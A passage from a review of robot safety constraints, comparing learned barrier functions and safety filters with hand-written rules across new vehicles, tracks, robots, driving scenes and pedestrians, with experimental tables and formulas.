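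Without the direction, a barrier could stay safe by assuming the weak braking everywhere, but it would then be too cautious from above. The trained barrier didn't make that assumption.

The same problem appeared on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The count requires twelve independent quantities, but the first set of coordinates supplied nine. When the drone hovered without rotating, the barrier built on those coordinates met its safety condition at only 70% of sampled states near the boundary, compared with 99% for a barrier with a full set.

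### A learned barrier against a written one

For the comparison, Bhave and Khound wrote a high-order barrier based on the distance to the obstacle and tried it with four gains. Both barriers used the same filter and nominal controller. In one test, the vehicles started from rest on 24 maps not used in development. In another, they started 0.6 to 2.5 m from an obstacle, moving towards it at up to 3.5 m/s. A collision was unavoidable from some of these fast starts, so the table counts a start as recoverable only if braking alone would have prevented contact. A constraint "accepts" a start if it classifies that state as safe.

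| Vehicle | Constraint | Fast starts accepted | Crashes from accepted starts | Crashes from recoverable starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Learned | 187 | 0 | 22 of 262 |
| Point mass | Rule, gain 1 | 1 | 0 | 61 of 262 |
| Point mass | Rule, gain 4 | 205 | 0 | 0 of 262 |
| Planar aircraft | Learned | 70 | 0 | 11 of 148 |
| Planar aircraft | Rule, gain 1 | 24 | 0 | 14 of 148 |
| Planar aircraft | Rule, gain 2 | 138 | 26 | 2 of 148 |
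| Planar aircraft | Rule, gain 4 | 235 | 84 | 2 of 148 |
| Quadrotor | Learned | 48 | 0 | 0 of 103 |
| Quadrotor | Rule, gain 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 of 103 |

The point mass is the simplest vehicle because it can accelerate immediately in any direction. On it, the rule with a gain of 4 did better than the learned barrier, because it accepted more fast starts and never crashed from a recoverable one. But the learned barrier did better than the rule at the other three gains. An engineer who had chosen a gain of 1 would have had 61 crashes with the rule, compared with 22 with the learned barrier.

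On the planar aircraft, which constraint is better depends on its use. If a planner uses it to decide which states the aircraft may enter, the learned barrier is better. It accepted 70 starts, and none led to a crash. Only one hand-coded rule accepted any starts without a crash, and it accepted 24. The high-gain rules accepted many starts from which braking could not have helped. If the aircraft is already in danger, the high-gain rules are better, with 2 crashes from recoverable starts compared with 11 for the learned barrier. The learned barrier did slightly better in runs from rest. It had no crashes in 288 runs and reached the goal in 97.6% of them, while the rules had between zero and three crashes and reached the goal in 88.5% to 92.4% of runs.

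On the quadrotor, neither the learned barrier nor the best rule crashed from rest, from an accepted fast start or from a recoverable one. The rule reached the goal slightly more often from rest (99.3% against 97.2%), but the learned barrier accepted more fast starts.

The two constraints did not always use the same information. The rule's safe region depends only on the obstacle's size, its distance and the closing speed, which are nearly all that matters for the point mass. The quadrotor's ability to stop also depends on its tilt and the direction to the obstacle. The learned barrier received both, but the rule's safe region ignored them. The results may therefore reflect the difference in inputs more than the learning. An engineer could try to write a rule that includes tilt and direction, but deriving one would be much harder than writing a distance rule.

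These results also call for caution because each learned barrier came from a single training seed and all the obstacles were stationary spheres. Although there were no crashes in 70 accepted starts, the true crash rate could still be about 4%. The quadrotor results in the table relied on the extra safeguard that simulates each command, and nobody has proved that this safeguard works. With the learned barrier alone, the quadrotor crashed in 5 of 576 runs from rest.

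Bhave and Khound tested the learned barrier for each vehicle on new maps, but with the same vehicle whose brakes they had simulated to label the training states. The new maps had one to four obstacles, like the training maps. In a harder test, the quadrotor flew among six to ten obstacles with narrow gaps. It crashed once in 288 runs when the safeguard used a one-step look-ahead and never when the look-ahead was longer. With the longer look-ahead, however, it reached the goal less often than with the hand-designed barrier.

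### New tracks and new grip

If the surface changes as well as the map, a constraint needs information about both. The inputs to the racing-car filter by Sahin and colleagues include a friction coefficient and an outline of the track edges for the next 254 m, drawn from the car's point of view. From these and the car's own motion, a network estimates whether the car can still stay on the track. The failure set is hand-coded and consists of states where the car's centre has crossed a track edge.

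To see what the friction input contributes, the researchers also trained a filter at a single grip level, 0.92. Using this filter at other grip levels is the learned equivalent of copying "1.19 m" to a new site. The table shows how often the car left the track with each filter, in 30 runs at each grip level on the 11 test tracks.

| Actual grip | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
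| Filter trained only at 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 53% | 53% |
| Filter that receives the grip | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter that was given the grip level had no violations in 180 runs, which puts the upper limit on its violation rate at 1.7% if the runs were independent. The other filter, though learned from data, gave no protection on slippery tracks.

The shared filter also handled changes in track layout better than changes in grip. Rebuilding it for each track added almost no speed, but rebuilding it for each grip level added up to 0.45 m/s.

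Someone still has to measure the track's grip coefficient, and the filter tolerated errors only up to about 0.10. On a fairly slippery track with a true grip of 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of runs when the filter's value was 0.2 too high and in 17% when it was 0.2 too low. Sahin's team also tried a cautious version designed for the worst grip within 10% of the measured value. On the test tracks, this version kept the car in bounds in every run and, at a grip of 0.92, reduced its speed by about 0.4 m/s.

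The researchers then put the filter in a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time, and the car's centre stayed inside in every session, even when the car was cornering and braking at close to 1 g. In separate laps with an automatic driver, the car was about as fast with a filter that had never trained on the test track as with one that had. The researchers tested only two track shapes, both on dry pavement. They gave the filter friction values between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface they had measured at 0.92, so they did not test the larger errors that caused failures in simulation. They defined safety by the position of the car's centre, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a violation.

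None of these tests included a hand-written rule. A rule that computes stopping distance from measured grip would also adjust to a wet floor, and it would be the natural baseline for a robot that drives in straight lines. It is harder to write a single formula for a car sliding through a bend.

### A fifth robot

A new robot's links, joints and speed limits all differ from those of the old one. In the CrossSafe experiments, Tabbara and colleagues gave their filter each moving link's position, orientation and speed, and its distance and direction from things in the camera images. The filter returns one score for the whole robot, and if the score is negative, a learned safety policy takes over the arms.

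The simulated robots had two arms and did five tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. The researchers placed a drink carton in the way and used a nominal planner that ignored it. They trained five filters, each on four of the five robots, and ran each filter 50 times on every task with every robot. On average, collisions fell from 64.1% of runs without a filter to 39.8% on familiar robots and 49.8% on unfamiliar ones. The averages hide large differences:

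| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and three others | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Franka | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5 | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |

Leaving Aloha or Piper out of training removed most or all of the filters' benefit on that robot. On ARX-X5 and UR5, the filters did slightly better when they had not trained on the robot, which may only reflect variation between training runs. Improvement on four of five robots is also weak evidence that the filters would help on a sixth.

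The researchers removed parts of the filter's input to see which ones mattered. Averaged over all unfamiliar robots, the removals made little difference, with collision rates between 49.7% and 53.4%. They seemed to matter more on the Franka, which has an extra joint in each arm. Its collision rate rose from 60.4% to 66.4% without the link speeds and related features, and to 79.2% without the distances and directions to nearby objects, well above the rate with no filter. The researchers tested only one trained filter of each type on an unfamiliar Franka, so this result needs repeating.

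On unfamiliar robots, the filter also reduced the average contact force in collisions from 180 N to 103 N, while task success fell only from 32.2% to 29.4%.

Tabbara and colleagues compared CrossSafe with the unfiltered planner, reduced versions of CrossSafe and a version built on another vision model, but not with a hand-coded safety constraint. The nominal planner can already plan around obstacles on its map, so one obvious baseline would be that planner with the carton added to the map. For a fair comparison, the carton's position would have to be estimated from the same camera images that CrossSafe uses, since the exact position would give the planner an advantage. Existing methods that compute safe motions from each robot's own geometry would also be good baselines.

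### Obstacles that the robot cannot see

In all these tests, the constraint took observations of the new layout as input. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that has to discover the layout. In the simplest task, an agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles and has to find a goal. It perceives only its own position and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle. Most obstacles and goals were near the centre during training but near the edges in the tests, so the agent could not succeed by interpolating between layouts it had practised on.

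The network's weights stay fixed during the test. Its input includes the remaining collision budget and a record of everything that has happened so far in the same room, so it can use earlier collisions to choose a better route. Over repeated attempts, the agent reached the goal more often and collided less, and the number of collisions in its worst attempt stayed close to the budget. The same held for two simulated robots in continuous space.

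A competing method that learned to imitate the progress of other safe-learning algorithms did almost as well in the grid. On the simulated robots, it earned more reward over time but did not collide less often. Two methods that adjusted their weights in the new layout without referring back to earlier attempts did not become safer.

Here the robot learns where obstacles are by running into them, which may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner among chair legs but not for a delivery robot among patients. Moeini and colleagues also did not test a hand-written rule. In the grid, a program that records every penalized square and never returns to it would be a strong baseline.

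### Driving planners on unusual roads

Driving researchers have compared rules and learning on a much larger scale. Many of them use nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. It scores each run from 0 to 100, based partly on progress and comfort, and a run scores zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

The best-known rule-based planner on nuPlan is PDM-Closed. It follows the centre of the lane and considers 15 options, combining five speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each option assuming that other vehicles keep their current velocity, then picks the one with the best combination of safety, progress and comfort. It brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds.

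A smaller benchmark, interPlan, adds situations that nuPlan rarely contains, such as crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists results on both benchmarks. The paper's own system, also called Mosaic, runs PDM-Closed alongside a partly learned planner and picks the better proposal at each step.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan | interPlan | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
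| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 | 50.9 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 | 48.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 | 57.7 |
| FlowDrive with added rules | Mixed | 93.0 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Mosaic | Mixed | 94.2 | 54.1 | 40.1 |

PDM-Closed scored higher than the two learned planners on both benchmarks, but despite its rules it lost about as many points as they did on unusual roads. *SAH-Drive* (2025) shows why with examples of accidents and construction zones, where PDM-Closed stops behind the obstruction because it cannot change lanes. In Le Large's results, PDM-Closed scored 9 when overtaking a parked vehicle and zero when getting past crashed cars. In medium and heavy traffic it scored about 61, while FlowDrive with added rules scored about 40.

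The planner's designers chose not to let it change lanes. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents another rule-based planner, which can replan its route around an obstruction and significantly outperforms PDM-Closed. A low interPlan score for PDM-Closed therefore partly reflects its particular rules rather than rule-based planning in general.

In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real work zones from dashcam videos recorded in 17 US cities and tested planners on 512 of these scenes. The learned planners had trained on a million nuPlan examples, but not on these scenes. The last column of the table shows how often the car left the lanes that the human driver had used, the measure that matters when cones divert traffic.

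| Planner | Type | Score | Collisions | Left the route's lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9% |
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| Pluto with added rules | Mixed | 57.5 | 4.7% | 17.8% |

In work zones, the rules had a clear advantage in avoiding collisions. PlanTF's low collision rate is weak evidence of safety, because the car made little progress. But PDM-Closed left the route's lanes more often than most of the others. It follows the lane centres on a map of the permanent road, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest helps in normal driving but hurts in work zones. Removing the moving traffic hardly changed the scores, so the layout was the main difficulty. Retraining PlanTF on work-zone scenes from even one city improved its results across all 17 cities.

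PDM-Closed and a learned planner usually differ in many ways at once. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) changed only the planner in UniAD, a driving system that learned both to interpret camera images and to plan. Look replaced UniAD's planner with each of sixteen textbook methods, which received the same detected cars, forecasts and road outlines. Look had tuned these methods on one dataset and used them unchanged in a photorealistic simulator with scenes from four datasets.

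UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 in the 436 test scenarios. The sixteen textbook planners averaged 33.5. Nine of them did better than UniAD's planner and seven did worse, and the best scored 41.8. Picking the best of sixteen after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage of rules, but the second-best planner, which used the same method for choosing speeds, scored 41.0. The gain was largest in scenarios where the best planner and UniAD's drove at similar speeds, so extra caution does not explain it.

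UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in its path in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. The textbook planner had no advantage when the other car steered towards the self-driving vehicle, because it avoids the positions where UniAD forecasts other cars will be, and those forecasts did not include the turn.

Learned planners can depend on familiar traffic as well. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a planner by letting copies of it drive among each other. It almost never caused a collision with its copies. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among simulated cars that followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, and more training did not close the gap. PDM-Closed scored 92.1 on nuPlan and this planner scored 67.2, but both scored about 42 on interPlan. The self-trained planner's score fell about half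 as much, mainly because it started lower.

Rule-based planners can benefit from easy traffic too. They scored lower on *nuPlan-R* (2025), where the simulated cars react more realistically, than on the original benchmark.

One learned planner, GigaFlow, did transfer well to nuPlan. It trained entirely in simulation, without any nuPlan recordings, and scored 93.8, higher than PDM-Closed. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, its training varied how much weight each simulated driver gave to different goals, which exposed GigaFlow to many driving styles. Training also took 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

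The final collision check is the part of these systems that most resembles a safety filter. Le Large and colleagues gave PDM-Closed and the partly learned planner the same hand-written check, which rejects any plan that leads to a collision within two seconds. Across 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenarios, running both planners resulted in 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. With the check, PDM-Closed alone had 17 collisions and the partly learned planner alone had 15. The hand-written check affected the number of collisions far more than the choice between a rule-based planner and a partly learned one.

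### Whether the constraint receives what changed

These results suggest that a constraint's inputs matter more than whether it was learned or hand-written. A learned barrier failed when its inputs left out the direction to the obstacle, and a learned filter failed when its inputs left out the grip. PDM-Closed used hand-written rules and still drove into the wrong lanes when its map didn't show the diversion. The evidence is cleanest for learned constraints, because researchers have added or removed one input while keeping the rest the same, which they have rarely done with hand-written rules.

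A constraint can fail even when it receives the right quantity. The value may be wrong, as when Sahin's filter received a friction coefficient that was 0.2 too high. A learned constraint may also fail on a correct value that lies outside its training data. CrossSafe received an accurate description of the Piper's arms and still made the robot collide more often.

Hand-written formulas have an advantage on new surfaces. Sahin's filter trained on friction coefficients down to 0.4, and nobody knows how it would behave at 0.1, which is typical of ice. The stopping-distance formula has no such lower limit, and gives about 2 m on ice for a robot moving at 2 m/s. But a network can take 254 m of track outline or a whole camera image as input, and an engineer would struggle to write a formula that uses either.

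Testers can look for a missing input before they move a robot. Bhave and Khound suggest searching for two states that have the same coordinates but change differently under the same command. In the corridor, a dry floor and a freshly mopped one are such a pair if the constraint receives only distance and speed. Neither tuning nor more training data can make that constraint brake at the right distance on both. It must either brake everywhere as early as the wet floor requires or receive a measurement of the floor.

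## Results with new people

Engineers can't measure every hospital visitor before the robot arrives and set the constraint to match, as they can with a floor's grip. People differ in how they walk and how close they let a robot come, and they react to what it does. How they affect a constraint also depends on whether they walk past the robot, teach it or drive it.

### Bystanders, demonstrators and operators

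A bystander shares the robot's space but doesn't control the robot. A constraint carries over to a new bystander if the robot meets the same safety requirement when that person walks faster, stops without warning or passes on an unexpected side.

A learned constraint is based on a demonstrator's data, so it carries over to new people if the boundary learned from one person also protects everyone else. Suppose two demonstrators each drive at 2 m/s, and one always slows down 1.5 m from a person while the other always slows down 1.1 m away. Both boundaries are safe on a level floor, where the corridor robot needs 1 m to stop, but only the first is safe on a ramp where it needs 1.3 m.

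An operator gives the commands that a safety filter checks, so a new operator is a new nominal controller. The filter has to prevent harm even if this person steers more wildly than any previous operator. Sahin's team tested their racing filter by having a professional driver try to leave the marked corridor, but a test with one driver is weak evidence of how the filter would perform with others.

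A setting that suits people in one role may not suit those in another. *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) trained a model to tune hand-coded planners as experts would, then collected ratings from the robot's users and from pedestrians. The two groups' ratings did not agree. The paper suggests that the experts tuned the planners mainly from the user's point of view and that the model learned to do the same.

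### Geometric planners against imitation

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, compared hand-coded and learned conduct around people using SCAND, a set of recordings from a busy university campus in Texas. Four people had driven two robots by remote control for 8.7 hours and 25 miles. At each moment in a recording, the researchers picked a point 10 m further along the driven path and gave it to a planner as a goal. They then compared the planned path $B$ with the driven path $D$:

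$$d = \max\Big\{\ \sup_{a \in D}\,\inf_{b \in B}\lVert a-b\rVert,\ \ \sup_{b \in B}\,\inf_{a \in D}\lVert a-b\rVert\ \Big\}$$

The Hausdorff distance $d$ between two paths is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. Raj and colleagues call a plan "socially compliant" if $d$ is below a threshold, such as 1 m.

The researchers tested four geometric planners, which compute a route from a map and measured obstacles, at their default settings. The simplest, move_base, treats people like any other obstacle. The other three penalize routes that pass near people or are designed to keep people comfortable. move_base did best, staying within 1 m of the human driver's path in about 80% of scenes. In roughly 5% of scenes, the geometric planners were more than 3 m off. The researchers inspected 50 of these scenes and found situations that call for judgement,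 such as driving slowly up to a queue and relying on people to make room.

The learned planner used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy what the demonstrators did. On SCAND scenes kept for testing, the network stayed closer to the human paths than move_base did. The researchers then recorded new demonstrations in a laboratory, where people staged head-on meetings, crossings and following. The network did much worse on these, while move_base performed the same, so the learned planner had the larger generalisation gap. The new scenes changed the place and the type of encounter as well as the people, so the drop can't be attributed to the people alone.

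Raj's team then built a hybrid. A classifier $M$ looks at the scene $S$ and predicts whether the geometric plan $C(S)$ would be close enough to what a human would do. If not, the robot uses the learned plan $L(S)$:

$$B = \begin{cases} C(S) & \text{if } M(S) = 1 \\ L(S) & \text{if } M(S) = 0 \end{cases}$$

They trained $L$ only on scenes in which the geometric planner had strayed too far from the human path. On each set of recordings, the hybrid did about as well as the better single planner.

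On real robots, the hybrid needed more hand-written rules. The robot chose its planner by a vote over the classifier's recent outputs, so that it wouldn't keep switching back and forth. If it came within a set distance of any obstacle, it switched to the hand-coded geometric planner for a set time, so that planner always controlled the robot at the range where a collision was most likely. The researchers chose the distance and time by trial and error for each robot and location, so these numbers did not carry over either.

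### Ratings from people who met the robots

The team tested all three planners on a wheeled robot, the Jackal, at George Mason University and on a legged one, the Spot, at the University of Texas. Ten people took part in each type of encounter. Each person did five runs with each planner, in shuffled order, and filled in a questionnaire after every run, with higher scores being better.

| Robot and encounter | Geometric | Imitation | Hybrid |
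|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The learned planner scored higher than the geometric one in three of the six rows, and the hybrid scored highest in four. But these ratings average answers about courtesy and clarity with answers about near-collisions, so they don't measure violation rates. In one head-on run with the Jackal, the geometric planner passed very close to the person. The learned planner avoided the person but drove so near the wall that the researchers had to take over. They also had to step in on other runs to stop the learned planner from hitting participants or their surroundings. A safety test would count each of these interventions as a violation,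 even if the participant liked how the robot moved.

The robot's body also affected the scores. The geometric planner could not make the Spot sidestep, and Raj and colleagues suspect that the lack of sidestepping looked unnatural on a legged robot. Each person's fifteen runs are not independent, so the effective sample size for each row is closer to ten than to 150.

Some later studies would be even harder to interpret as safety tests. In *Point of View* (2026), a robot drove through a group of pedestrians along two paths fixed in advance, one from a hand-coded planner and one from a policy trained in simulation. This is a sensible way to study how people perceive a style of motion, but the robot couldn't respond to a bystander who did something new.

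### What closeness to a path leaves out

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a wide corridor and the demonstrator passes on the left with 1 m of clearance. A planner that passes on the right with the same clearance is just as safe, but it fails the test because its path is about 2 m from the demonstrator's. A planner that passes on the left with only 10 cm of clearance counts as compliant, because its path is 0.9 m from the demonstrator's.

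The measure also compares only the shapes of two paths, not their timing, so a robot that takes a corner at 2 m/s gets the same score as one that takes it at 0.5 m/s. A plan that reaches a crossing at the same moment as a pedestrian can get a perfect score. And the people in a recording can't react to a robot that behaves differently from the demonstrator.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrated path may not be the only acceptable one. The path treated as correct also reflects the habits of the four demonstrators. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, recounts the contest and examines the problem of classifying SCAND's demonstrators.

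*RESONATE* (2026) gives some support to the surprising result that social rules did not help. It compared hand-coded planners on a real robot by asking people to rate them instead of measuring paths. Adding a penalty zone around each person to the Dynamic Window Approach, the method move_base uses to steer, left the ratings mostly unchanged. Participants often rated this family of planners among the safest, but the only statistically significant difference in all the ratings was in how natural the robot looked in a narrow turn.

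### Newer planners in five countries

Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, repeated the path comparison on a much broader set of recordings, in which eight teams in five countries drove seven robots through crowds for 29 hours. A geometric planner came about as close to the human paths as it did on SCAND, measured by Hausdorff distance. But it failed to produce a plan twice as often per minute and four times as often per 5 m travelled.

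Most failures occurred because a pedestrian was standing on the goal. The human driver reached that spot a few seconds later, when the pedestrian had presumably moved on, so some of these failures come from the way the test sets goals. The failures still weaken the claim that geometric planners are unaffected by new scenes. A planner that stops whenever the crowd is dense can have a good average distance on the scenes where it finds a path.

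The same paper tested two stronger learned planners, ViNT and NoMaD, both trained partly on SCAND. ViNT's average error at the end of its predicted path was 0.46 m on SCAND and 0.85 m on the new recordings. NoMaD's rose from 0.79 m to 1.44 m. The two planners predict different numbers of steps, so their errors can't be compared. On a third dataset, which neither had trained on, their errors were about as high as on the new recordings. This repeats the 2023 result for learned planners. Marpally and colleagues did not score the geometric planner on the same scale, so they did not fully repeat the 2023 comparison, and closeness to a demonstrator's path does not measure safety.

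Constraints that rely on predicting where people will walk have a related problem, because the predictions can be much less accurate for new people. Researchers tested five models, trained on two small, older datasets, that predict pedestrians' positions 4.8 seconds ahead. Even counting only the best of its 20 predictions, the newest model, from 2025, had a final error of 0.41 m on familiar data and 1.06 m for moving pedestrians in the new recordings. A 2021 model had a larger error on the familiar data, 0.47 m, but about the same error on the new recordings, 1.05 m.

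### How much people differ

In the same recordings, pedestrians in Germany and the United States mostly passed each other on the right. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, though less clearly in narrow corridors. A hand-written "keep right" rule would be wrong in Tokyo, but an engineer could correct it with one setting. A planner that had learned the same habit from American demonstrations would need new data or an input that identifies the country.

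The effect of culture on walking speed is harder to separate from the effect of place. People walked slowly at the Japanese sites, but one of these was a science museum, where visitors stop to look at things. In open areas, people kept a similar amount of space in front of them at all the sites. Seven of the eight sites were university campuses, so the differences among a country's ordinary streets and hospitals may be larger.

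In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) measured how close people let a robot come. A humanoid 1.18 m tall walked at 0.4 m/s towards 41 seated participants, who pressed a button when it was as close as they found comfortable. The researchers repeated this in two rooms and with four arm positions. The table gives the distance from the robot's centre to the chair's centre for two of these positions.

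| Arms | Average stopping distance | Distance that satisfies 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging down | 0.62–0.66 m | 0.88 m |
| Stretched forward | 0.98 m | 1.47 m |

If a robot with its arms stretched out stopped at the average distance, it would be half a metre too close for a fifth of the participants. A single fixed distance also doesn't account for arm position. If the robot used 0.88 m as its limit in every posture and approached with its arms out to 1.10 m from a person, about 36% of people would be expected to stop it. Lowering its arms first would reduce this to about 8%.

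Distance is only part of what makes people comfortable around a robot. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) sent a robot past 32 volunteers in a hallway. On a scale from 1 to 5, comfort averaged 4.04 when the robot drove at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s. Comfort rose steeply as the minimum distance increased to about 0.5 m, then levelled off. It was most strongly linked to projected time to collision, which combines distance and speed. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) also concludes that minimum distance is not the dominant factor.

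Jafari and colleagues combined six such measurements into a predictor of comfort. When it predicted that a pedestrian was comfortable, the odds that the pedestrian was comfortable were 3.67 times as high as when it didn't. For example, if half of the pedestrians it didn't predict to be comfortable were comfortable, about 79% of those it did predict to be comfortable would be. The predictor may be accurate enough to choose between two safe paths, but it is far too uncertain to be the only safety constraint.

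Familiarity made no clear difference over five consecutive passes. The spread of ratings also stayed about the same, which Jafari's team take as a sign of consistent differences between people. Weeks of daily contact might have a different effect, which neither study was designed to measure.

There is even less evidence on age. The oldest participant was 44 in one study and 41 in the other, and neither study included children. Marpally and colleagues cite a large survey that found the distances people prefer to keep from each other differ significantly by country, age and gender, but people may not treat robots as they treat strangers.

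*GRACE* (2025) offers a promising way to adapt handovers to people with disabilities. It uses scores of a person's physical function to predict how far they can move, and a robot uses the prediction to decide where to hand over an object. In a study with a real robot, users rated the method as more responsive to their abilities than a simple hand-written rule. The method gives the constraint a measurement of the new person, much as Sahin's filter received the grip of a new track. However, its safety measure was a rating related to how near the gripper came to the user's hand, not a count of injuries or contacts.

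Tests with new people often change the site and the robot too, which makes differences in the results hard to explain. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) ran a user study in two laboratories. People in the laboratory with the smaller robot moved more smoothly and got more done, but they reported more discomfort. They tended to ignore the robot and reach around it, and it sometimes got stuck in front of where they were trying to reach. The study can't separate the effect of the robot's size from the effects of other differences between the sites.

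### Constraints taught by end users

If people differ so much, each could teach the robot a personal constraint. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, built a system for this called SECURE. Users can't safely demonstrate a collision, so they show "near-dangerous" states, which the robot would have to pass through before it could do harm. A user might hold an arm as close to the stationary robot as feels acceptable, then move it closer to show what feels too close. The system fits a barrier function $h$ by minimising

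$$\sum_{s\ \text{safe}} \max(-h(s),\,0)\ +\ \sum_{s\ \text{near-dangerous}} \max(h(s),\,0)$$

The first sum grows when the function classifies a safe state as dangerous, and the second when it classifies a near-dangerous state as safe. While the robot works, SECURE samples possible actions from the learned policy, uses a model of the robot to discard those that would let $h$ fall too fast, and averages the rest. If the average is itself unsafe, the robot uses the safe sample closest to that average.

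Twelve people used SECURE to teach a robot arm to set down a cup of coffee while they reached for a book. Each spent less than an hour teaching, which included showing how far the cup could tilt. The researchers trained one barrier on each participant's own data and one on everybody's, and did the same for the policy that moves the cup. Every participant then tried each of the four combinations of barrier and policy three times. The safety scores are out of 42.

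| Policy learned from | Barrier learned from | Safety | Perceived safety | Task (out of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 31.3 | 33.2 | 73.3 |
| Own data | Everyone's data | 33.3 | 35.4 | 77.1 |
| Everyone's data | Own data | 35.4 | 36.4 | 81.6 |
| Everyone's data | Everyone's data | 35.3 | 35.8 | 73.6 |

A shared policy with a personal barrier received the highest scores, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this may show the value of personal training. None of the differences was statistically significant. On safety, the personal barrier scored only 0.1 points higher than the shared barrier when used with the shared policy, and 2 points lower with the personal policy, so the shared barrier did slightly better on average.

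An average can hide how differently participants experienced the same barrier. One participant felt that the robot with the shared barrier was aiming the cup at their face, while another called that barrier "overly safe". A participant who tried a personal barrier said it was "exactly how I defined my comfort zone".

The study did not test either barrier on a new person, because the shared data included each participant's own data. Testing this would require a leave-one-person-out test. Removing one person's data, a twelfth of the total, may change the results little for a typical participant but could change them a lot for an unusual one. Earlier work on personal settings had the same limitation. *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022) tested its controllers with new starting points, new goals and new positions for the person, but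 not with new people.

Few published user studies train a safety constraint on some people and count its violations with others, so there is no good evidence yet on whether fixed or personal settings keep new people safer. A passer-by, such as a hospital visitor who meets a robot for five seconds, won't spend an hour teaching it, so the robot needs a setting that works without any data about that person. Personal teaching makes more sense for an operator, or for a patient who uses the same robot every day.

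An operator can also teach a robot how to warn. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, use a barrier condition to compute a safe command and push back on the operator's control device in proportion to the difference from the actual command. Operators replay a drive and mark how strong the push should have been at a few moments. The system leaves the barrier alone and adjusts only two gains in the condition

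$$\ddot h \ \ge\ -k_1 h - k_2 \dot h$$

The robot always executes the operator's command, so an operator who ignores the push can still crash. If a filter enforced the same condition, a preference could also break the filter's guarantee, because the condition matches the high-order barrier only if $k_2^2 \ge 4k_1$. With $k_1 = 4$ and $k_2 = 2$, a robot that starts at rest 1 m from the boundary and accelerates toward it as hard as the condition allows will overshoot by 16 cm.

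Using a stop button requires less effort from the teacher. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* presents a method that learns from stop signals, and lists other options, including steering the robot back to safety and physically outlining the safe area. The method's guarantee depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones, and they might not if the new user is more nervous or more daring.

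### The average and the worst-served person

An average over people, like an average over buildings, can hide one very bad result. Suppose a learned constraint has a violation rate of 1% with nine people and 31% with a tenth, who uses a wheelchair, which the training data didn't include. Its average is 4%. A fixed rule with a rate of 5% for everyone has a worse average, but its worst rate is about a sixth of the learned constraint's. A hospital that compared only averages would choose the robot with the learned constraint, despite the greater danger to wheelchair users.

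A small random sample will often miss the people a robot serves worst. If one visitor in 50 uses a wheelchair, a sample of 12 people has a 78% chance of including no wheelchair users, and a sample of 60 still has a 30% chance. Testers who care about the worst-served people therefore have to deliberately recruit wheelchair users, children and people who walk with a frame, and report their results separately.

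### A floor that preferences cannot lower

A personal setting can raise the safety of the worst-served person, but it can also lower somebody's safety below what physics allows. Suppose a patient who likes the corridor robot teaches it to start braking 0.6 m away. At 2 m/s it would hit the patient at about 1.3 m/s. One remedy is to let preferences change only the clearance that remains after the robot has stopped:

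$$d_q = S + \max(m,\ p_q)$$

Here $d_q$ is the distance at which the robot starts to brake for person $q$, $S$ is the distance the robot and the person cover before the robot stops, $m$ is the minimum clearance an engineer sets, and $p_q$ is the clearance the person prefers. If the person is standing still, $S$ is 1 m. With $m$ at 0.3 m, the robot brakes at 1.3 m for someone who would accept 0.1 m, and at 2.2 m for someone who wants 1.2 m.

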